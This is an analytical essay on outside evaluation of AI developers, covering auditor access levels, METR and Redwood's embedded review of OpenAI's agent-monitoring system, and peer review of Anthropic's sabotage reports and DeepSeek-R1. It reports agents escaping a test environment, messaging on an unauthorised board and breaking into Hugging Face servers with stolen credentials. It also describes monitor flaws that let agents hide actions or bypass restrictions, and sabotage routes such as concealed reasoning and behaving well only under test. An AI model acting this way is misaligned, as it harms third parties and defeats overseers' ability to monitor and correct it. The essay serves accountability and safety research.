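Technology companies have disputed the need for such access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *AuditBench* now lends it some support, since black-box tools performed best there. But an auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box tool, so the result is a reason to use black-box tools first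 when time is limited, not a reason to refuse white-box access. The experiments support a modest version of Casper and colleagues' claim. Deeper access makes some flaws much easier to find, but auditors who have it can still miss them.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities, with each level including everything in the one before. They matched the levels to standards in the European Union's code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail.

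| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Replies and written reasoning, versions without refusals, filters switched off | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, more flexible fine-tuning, direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, statements about internal test results | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
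| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | The largest gains, or releases that depend on the result |
| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 access clearly feasible for frontier companies. It would allow much of what worked in the experiments. *AuditBench*'s best tools need only level 1, provided the interface lets evaluators do more than chat. The retraining that overcame sandbagging needs level 2, and sparse autoencoders and similar tools need level 3.

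The levels are a poorer fit for training data. Evaluators would get a detailed breakdown of the data only at level 3, although searching it was one of the most useful techniques in the hidden-goal game. A developer could let evaluators run supervised searches of its data without giving them gradients, and the levels probably shouldn't tie the two together. Charnock and colleagues say that companies can mix levels, but that one kind of access can't always replace another. For example, evaluators may struggle to find a hidden trigger in a model's behaviour from its replies alone, even if they have all the training data.

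### Deep access without a public release

None of this requires a developer to publish its weights, because evaluators can work through its servers or on its premises. Casper and colleagues describe one arrangement in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and mock data, which they can examine freely, and the developer then runs the tests on the real ones. For work that needs more freedom, they point to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into secure facilities. Auditors can also sign confidentiality agreements, and they may be a smaller risk to a company's secrets than its own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

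Supervised access still depends on the developer's consent. Developers need to be able to object to requests, because some combinations could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, but they could abuse this power to block inconvenient tests. Casper and colleagues expect companies to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They wrote this in 2026, before METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI later that year.

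Most of the experience with these methods therefore comes from open weights. *AuditBench*'s main results, the replication of Marks's model and the sandbagging game all used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had published. Weaknesses that researchers found by studying open weights have also applied to closed models. Supervised access can give auditors most of what they need to examine a particular closed model, but researchers first have to invent and test the tools, which is far easier on a model they can download. The model doesn't have to be the most capable available. Llama 3.3 was a year old when two of these three studies appeared.

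## METR and Redwood Research inside OpenAI in 2026

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research looked for flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor the AI agents working inside the company, rather than in models, as the auditing experiments had. Outsiders normally can't access this system. Having a model's weights would not have helped the two groups, because the monitoring system is separate software that runs on OpenAI's computers.

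GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September by Charnock, Casper and others, explains why such systems need outside review. Most external evaluators have tested models through outside interfaces before release, but the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. A company can use a model on its own code long before releasing it to customers.

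### Three weeks on site

The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

The monitoring system looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend. The evaluators wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered, and whether an agent could in principle disable or evade it. They assessed the system as it existed on and before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so some findings may have been out of date by the time they left.

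They found several new vulnerabilities. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring. Another could have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass its restrictions and do anything that the person running it had permission to do, which might be a great deal if that person was a senior engineer. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. None of these findings is about something an agent actually did.

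The researchers also estimated how much of the agents' activity inside OpenAI the system could monitor at all. For agents running on GPT-5.5 or anything stronger, the figure was only about 75 to 94 per cent. Coverage is not the same as detection, because a monitor can look at a bad action and miss it. If bad actions are spread evenly over the traffic, then

share of bad actions caught = share of traffic monitored × share of monitored bad actions recognised

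If bad actions were spread evenly across OpenAI's traffic, a monitor that recognised 90 per cent of those it saw would have caught between 68 and 85 per cent of all bad actions. But an agent that wanted to hide and knew which traffic the monitor skipped could misbehave only there. The ways of disabling the monitor therefore matter more than the coverage figure.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood stated that they had not verified this. Verifying it would require trying the same attacks, and variations on them, on the repaired system. OpenAI's claim also covers only production safeguards, so flaws that it did not count as affecting the safeguards in use may remain unpatched.

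Two outsiders took three weeks to find new flaws in this software, which OpenAI wrote and could have searched at any time. This is good evidence that embedded evaluation can find things a developer misses. Being able to read the code probably helped the evaluators a great deal, but nobody can say how much because there was no second team working from outside for comparison.

### What the public got to read

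OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some previous evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, relaying a CNBC report, notes that the pilot was never meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

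OpenAI had a good reason to keep most of the 61 pages private. They presumably explain how to escape its monitoring, and its own agents might read a published version. But readers can't tell whether a summary leaves out dangerous details or embarrassing conclusions unless the evaluators are free to say what kind of material is missing.

These terms were partly new. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that the company reviewed and approved external evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It included excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, which treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's own terms as confidential, so an evaluator who signed one might have been unable to tell readers what she had agreed to.

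METR negotiated better terms for a review of several companies in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that participating companies had no right to approve the report on the industry as a whole. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but acknowledged that it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability. The OpenAI pilot a few months later gave evaluators unusually deep access but less freedom to describe what they found. Companies may well expect evaluators to accept such limits in return for deeper access. This arrangement serves the public poorly, because the public benefits from deep access only if it eventually learns something from it.

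### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On 11–13 July, while the pilot was being arranged, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, used stolen credentials and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to get information for a task. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it brought in METR to investigate.

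Two METR researchers and one Redwood researcher did the work. They first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They received OpenAI's records of what the agents had done and written. Hugging Face could study the break-in from its own side, but only OpenAI had the records of how the agents had planned it.

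The investigators published their report on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. An outsider could hardly have learned any of this from the damage at Hugging Face.

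Three people could not read everything on the board. Even if each had worked ten hours on all six days and done nothing else, they would have had about nine seconds per item. They had to delegate much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

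This weakens the account of why hundreds of agents acted as they did more than it weakens findings about particular messages, which a person can check against the original record in a minute. The broader account depends on summaries of material that no human had read in full, so the investigators were right to state it cautiously. More time would have helped, as would better tools for following many agents at once, which Greenblatt acknowledged that researchers still lack.

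### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An ordinary researcher at either company can read internal discussions, ask any colleague a question and follow up something odd without requesting permission. In a proposal published in October, METR similarly said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

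Ten days after the pledge, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was time to fix findings before publication. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure, and it is reasonable as long as the time is limited.

In October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he added, "To be clear,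 talking to METR was my job." Balesni denied leaking company secrets and said that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the longer statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, but did not say what the breach was. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

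Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. Either way, an employee who had watched this happen would think carefully before telling an evaluator anything she had not cleared with a manager. Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them where the weak parts are, because they can't read a whole company's code in a few weeks.

Anthropic made its commitment first but has shown less progress. NPR's report on OpenAI's November programme mentions Anthropic's plan only as something the company had said it would set up. Anthropic had some earlier experience, since one of its staff had started a red-teaming collaboration with METR, separately from the early 2026 review, and METR reported some of the findings. But that collaboration was for a particular exercise and fell well short of having evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access.

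### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates model behaviour, and Goodfire makes interpretability tools. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. California had just sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents.

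| Assessor | What it will examine | Access described at the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks | Saved versions of the model from during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
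| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their written reasoning and selected tests |
| Goodfire | Unwanted behaviour during training, and how to correct it | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

These are useful projects. Apollo will look separately at whether training rewarded models for undermining control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. This division is sensible because a model that behaves well in every test might still misbehave in internal use. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run and test the model at several stages. An evaluator who sees only the finished model might never learn when a problem began.

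None of this amounts to employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In an NPR report carried by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

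In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but raised the more important objection that none of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could find that a monitoring system works well and never learn that managers had ignored its warnings, and Slack would be one of the first places to look for evidence of that.

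### How independent are the evaluators?

Payment is the least worrying part. Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thought it looked like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire's work for OpenAI is still closer to consulting than to an audit.

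OpenAI has much more power over the scope. It must approve each Transluce staff member who enters, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to limit its refusals.

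Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, so it can appeal to someone other than the managers whose work it is examining, although the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

OpenAI hosts these reviews voluntarily and can also end the relationship by declining to renew it. Two of the evaluators already hoped to do further reviews when they started. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, though the details aren't settled, and METR's second review of the monitoring system depends on agreement about its scope. Both evaluators are therefore reporting on a company whose permission they need for their next project.

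In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the evaluators' own rules can't deal with this. He examined AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum standard that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. In his view, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and founds an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. During an evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

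This extreme example is evidence of gaps in a rule, not of misconduct by any of these evaluators. METR and Redwood did publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But outsiders could not expect to see this kind of pressure, because it would mostly affect what evaluators chose not to ask for or which sentences they softened before anyone else read them. A stricter rule on job offers would be easy to write, but no conflict-of-interest policy can remove an evaluator's need to be invited back. Longer contracts that a company couldn't cancel over an unfavourable report would reduce that need. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would also make it much more noticeable if a company suddenly ended an evaluator's access.

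Mother Jones concluded that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's description of the terms matches what the evaluators have published. The evaluators can judge independently if they are honest, but OpenAI controls much of the evidence they judge.

### What the new terms let them publish

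The November agreements fixed one fault in the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". Transluce has editorial control over its report and can also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions had a meaningful effect.

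Conversations with employees are harder to use. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was off for a week in October. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the records. If it can't, and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI refused and that this limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not how serious it was. If the engineer was not on OpenAI's approved list and had approached Apollo herself, Apollo would also have had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to approach Apollo this way after the October firings.

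There is a fair reason to require confirmation, since office rumours are often wrong and a public report can do lasting damage. But a company could have a chance to correct a claim without the power to keep it out of the report, which is how newspapers routinely treat the companies they cover.

The restriction on Transluce matters more. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it has access to at least one. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, but they can't test internal-only models, which is a large part of the reason for placing evaluators inside OpenAI. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee and may still lead to fixes, though the public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

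### The fear of leaks

Reuters reported in October that companies fear evaluators who have worked inside them will carry proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because evaluators work for several developers and sometimes take jobs at one of them. A researcher who has spent months reading OpenAI's training code could not forget it on joining another laboratory, and even a general hint that a certain training method had failed could save a competitor months of work.

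The summer pilot dealt with the simplest form of the problem, copying files, by keeping the devices on site and accompanying visitors. These precautions don't stop evaluators from sharing what they remember, so the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Waiting periods before an evaluator can join a competitor would address this risk directly. They would also protect the evaluation, because an evaluator who expects to work for the developer next year has a reason to please it.

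Such measures apply to the person and do not limit what she reports. Redaction is still necessary for source code, training methods and working exploits. But worry about rivals does not justify a company hiding that a redaction exists, or suppressing the bare finding that an internal model tried to deceive its monitors, because a competitor could not use either fact to build anything.

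## Peer review of safety claims by Nature and METR

Peer reviewers mostly read what a company has written and judge whether its evidence supports its conclusions, while embedded evaluators look for problems from inside the company. In 2025 two developers sought very different kinds of peer review. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, submitted a paper about its open-weight model R1 to the journal Nature. Anthropic asked METR to criticise its argument that two of its closed models were unlikely to commit serious sabotage.

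### DeepSeek-R1 in Nature

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. Anyone could download the weights and build on them, although *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that the release did not include the training data. Nature published the R1 paper on 17 September, almost eight months after the release, together with the referees' reports.

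R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down wording that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said it becomes very hard to evaluate whether AI systems pose risks unless developers share much of this process publicly.

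In a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek addresses the suspicion of contamination, meaning that R1 had seen its test questions during training. DeepSeek had removed any text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this would not catch paraphrases, so it also tested R1 on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, which came out after R1's training. R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems, compared with 79.8 per cent for the 2024 edition. This is good evidence that memorised answers explain little of the earlier score, though one year's problems may be harder than another's.

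Another suspicion was that R1 had learned to reason by copying OpenAI's models. DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on AI-generated text, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It also applied its training method to a small model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The small model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, while a conventionally trained version scored 7.9 per cent. The method can therefore work without examples of another model's reasoning, but the experiment doesn't prove that R1 itself learned nothing from OpenAI's models.

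The supplement's safety report covers both the bare model and DeepSeek's own online service, which adds a filter. The filter uses a list of keywords to flag suspicious exchanges. Another DeepSeek model, V3, then checks each flagged exchange against 11 written standards and decides whether to withdraw the reply. DeepSeek compared R1 with and without this filter on HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, and on 1,120 questions of its own in Chinese and English. It then combined its own questions with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232.

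| | R1 without the filter | R1 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench safety score (higher is safer) | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Unsafe answers when a jailbreak was added | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Refusals when a jailbreak was added | 1.9% | 87.3% |

People who download R1 get the model without the filter, so the figures on the left apply to them. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing these figures, and it advised other companies that run R1 to add a similar filter. But the advice came late, because DeepSeek was still compiling the safety report at least two months after the release. The report includes comparison scores that DeepSeek copied from a public leaderboard in April 2025.

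Some of DeepSeek's conclusions don't fit its own figures. It wrote that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal behaviour. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6 per cent of these questions with the filter, which supports the claim, but to 28.9 per cent without it, the worst result of any model in the comparison. DeepSeek also blamed open models' weakness against jailbreaks on downloaded copies lacking a filter. But without a filter, V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, gave unsafe answers to only 36.4 per cent of the jailbreak questions. Most of R1's weakness must come from something else, perhaps its reasoning training. These claims passed peer review, but readers can spot the problems because DeepSeek published the tables.

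The tests also measured whether a grader considered R1's answers unsafe, not how much those answers would help an attacker. They therefore provide little evidence about whether R1 could help an amateur complete the difficult steps of making a biological weapon.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a published critique of the study, objects to the limited safety evaluations and the opaque account of the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data. It quotes DeepSeek's statement in the supplement that V3's base model learned only from web pages and e-books, and another statement from the company about proprietary data from outside suppliers. Readers cannot tell whether the two statements concern different models.

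### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considers whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations that might arise under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models.

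They examined nine routes to catastrophe. For example, a model might do deliberately poor safety research, plant hidden weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of its successors, copy itself to outside computers, or mislead officials in a major government. Three general claims supported the conclusion for all nine. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. On such tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of what it had done. And it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

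METR started its official review on 20 August 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the unpublished material that Anthropic shared. A small team received the unredacted draft of the risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. The team could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel.

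METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, which included stating whether it had quietly trained the model to do worse at dangerous tasks and whether it knew of any reason the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account did not substantially contradict the answers, but METR could hardly have detected deliberate deception by the company from a single interview.

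### What METR disputed and what Anthropic changed

One of METR's questions revealed a mistake. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning and act on them anyway. Anthropic at first said that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

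METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, and with its conclusion on each of the nine routes. It fully accepted the claim about complex tasks but only mostly accepted the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctually", without reasoning about them in writing. The model might also recognise a test without writing this down, and behave well only because it was being tested. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

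Anthropic had cited experiments with deliberately flawed models, including the one in which three of four teams discovered a hidden goal. METR considered this success unsurprising, and weak evidence that Anthropic would catch something subtler, because the planted behaviour was broad and easy to trigger and some auditors could search the training data. METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting training data, which might be easy even for a weak model if a company takes no precautions.

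An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than half of the original ones or persuaded METR to drop them. None of METR's objections overturned the conclusion, but readers now know that Anthropic's case depended heavily on Opus 4 being too weak to carry out complicated plans. Developers will have to replace that argument as their models improve. METR recommended that Anthropic find ways to put an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

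### The reviews of 2026

In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March version. According to the second review, Anthropic showed METR five passages removed from the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also used its own tests, including its measurement of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete. These tests made METR less dependent on Anthropic for evidence about the model's abilities, but not for evidence about how the company monitored the model.

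In May, METR (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's claims, that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR again published an original and an updated review, and advised readers to use the original because it assessed the report as METR had first received it. Each review has an appendix on how the two versions differ.

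Publishing both versions is a clear improvement on 2025. A review that appears only after the developer has fixed the problems makes the developer look more careful than it was. Readers of the 2025 review know how many issues METR originally raised, but they can't read the full list.

### How reviewing an argument differs from running tests

A reviewer of a safety argument checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions, whereas a tester examines what the model does. Without using the model, the reviewer can notice that a developer has forgotten a threat, that a result has another explanation, or that a conclusion is too confident. For example, METR remarked that Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could spoil particular safety experiments and paid too little attention to whether it could steer a research team towards unpromising ones. Testing would not have revealed this omission,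 because nobody had thought to design a test for it.

Reviewers can also find claims that depend on each other. For a model to get away with serious sabotage, all three of Anthropic's general claims would probably have to fail, so

chance of successful sabotage = P(able) × P(can hide it, if able) × P(wants to, if able and can hide it)

Suppose, for illustration, that each probability is one in ten, so the product is one in a thousand. But if training has taught the model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, Anthropic's tests for bad goals also become less reliable, because they depend partly on that reasoning. Raising the last probability to one in two for this reason would raise the product to one in 200, even though nobody has discovered any new bad behaviour. METR's objections to the second and third claims follow the same pattern.

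A reviewer still depends on the developer's data. Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and METR couldn't verify them. An argument can be logical but rest on a false number, and a reviewer who sees only the argument will probably approve it. Reviewers who can also run tests, as METR could in 2026, are in a better position.

### Objections and replies

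Nature's review was far too slow to influence R1's release, as the weights had been public for 240 days when the paper appeared. METR's 2025 review took ten weeks and covered a model that had been on sale since May. But reviewers can work faster once they know a developer's argument. METR published its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report 29 days after the date of the report's first version. Developers could also submit their list of threats and their test methods before they finish training, so that reviewers only have to assess the results afterward. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it asked outside experts to comment on its methods for testing gpt-oss. Review before release matters most for open weights because nobody can withdraw them once they are public.

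Qualified reviewers are scarce too. Few people understand both AI training and the ways a model might undermine a company, and developers want the same people for embedded evaluations. A common format for reporting tests would save them time. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025, lists what a developer should report about its tests of chemical and biological abilities. This includes which threat a test concerns, how the developer built and scored it, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, how well human experts did, and how the result affected the developer's conclusions. A biologist who knows little about language models could then notice that a test had no expert baseline without spending a week asking for details.

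DeepSeek's supplement reports that R1 attempted each AIME problem 64 times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, and gives the settings that controlled how randomly the model picked its words. Such details are useful because another laboratory can use the same settings and see whether it gets the same score. A standard for tests can't cover everything that matters in a safety argument, though. METR wanted Anthropic to identify which pieces of evidence would have changed Anthropic's conclusion if they had come out differently, and every developer should have to do that.

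The 2025 review dealt reasonably well with companies' objection that outsiders can't judge an argument whose evidence is confidential. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could tell that it had removed nothing elsewhere. METR read the redacted passages and agreed that they concerned either possible misuse or commercial secrets. METR found some of them important to its assessment and recommended that Anthropic summarise them, and Anthropic published more about the differences between its models. Readers still have to trust METR on these points, but that is better than trusting the company alone.

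METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to let Anthropic check the review before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR understood that the check was only for leaks of confidential information, but this understanding was informal. Future agreements should put it in writing, because a company that disliked a review's conclusions might dispute what was agreed.

A few details are dangerous in themselves, such as working jailbreaks and the weak points of a monitoring system, but a public review can usually omit them. Readers don't need to see the jailbreaks used on R1 to understand that they got unsafe answers 86 per cent of the time. Reviews may also end up in the training data of AI models, since developers train them on text from the internet. METR suggested that Anthropic try removing discussions of how a model might scheme from its training data, and it put a unique string at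 the end of its own review so that developers can find and exclude the document.

Anthropic chose its own reviewer, METR, and could have chosen a less critical one, whereas Nature's editors picked the referees for DeepSeek's paper. METR did publish its disagreements, but it depends on being invited back, as embedded evaluators do. Developers could fix this by letting an independent body appoint the reviewers and giving those reviewers the access that METR had. Publishing the evidence also helps, because it lets people who weren't appointed review the claims, as DeepSeek's critics did.

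### What open weights add

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the R1 paper, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve its methods. Because R1's weights are open, they can also repeat the tests without asking the company. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) published a safety assessment of R1 and other reasoning models in February, seven months before the R1 paper appeared in Nature. They used existing benchmarks, jailbreaks and hidden instructions.

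Outsiders can even rebuild part of DeepSeek's filter, because V3's weights are public and DeepSeek published the full instructions that V3 follows when it reviews an exchange. The main missing piece is the keyword list. If another laboratory found a rate of unsafe answers much higher than 4.3 per cent, it would have to work out whether its own keyword list caused the difference.

The weights are much less useful for checking how DeepSeek made the model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that DeepSeek had not fully released its implementation details. Nobody outside the company can confirm that it removed six million mathematical texts, or search the remaining data for copies of the test questions.

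Open weights would have settled only some of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. METR suspected that Opus 4 might manage hour-long programming tasks reliably if someone ran it a thousand times and took the most common answer. Anyone with the weights and enough money could have tested that. But METR had to ask Anthropic how it used the model on its own research, how well its monitors worked, and how training had affected what the model wrote in its reasoning, because no one could have learned these things from the weights.

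## The release of gpt-oss and its testing before and after

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, called gpt-oss, after years of keeping its new language models closed. Their licence lets anyone use, alter and sell them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, has about 21 billion and needs 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on many laptops.

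Nature published its review of DeepSeek's R1 almost eight months after DeepSeek released the weights. OpenAI asked for outside criticism before it released gpt-oss, while it could still improve its tests or decide against the release. It mainly wanted reviewers to criticise an experiment in which its own researchers had tried to make a model as dangerous as they could.

### Why OpenAI trained its own model for harm

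Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated misuse risk by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this measures only the released version. An attacker can retrain the model, and people had already published "uncensored" copies of many earlier open models. The OpenAI researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves, a process they call malicious fine-tuning, and tested the resulting models.

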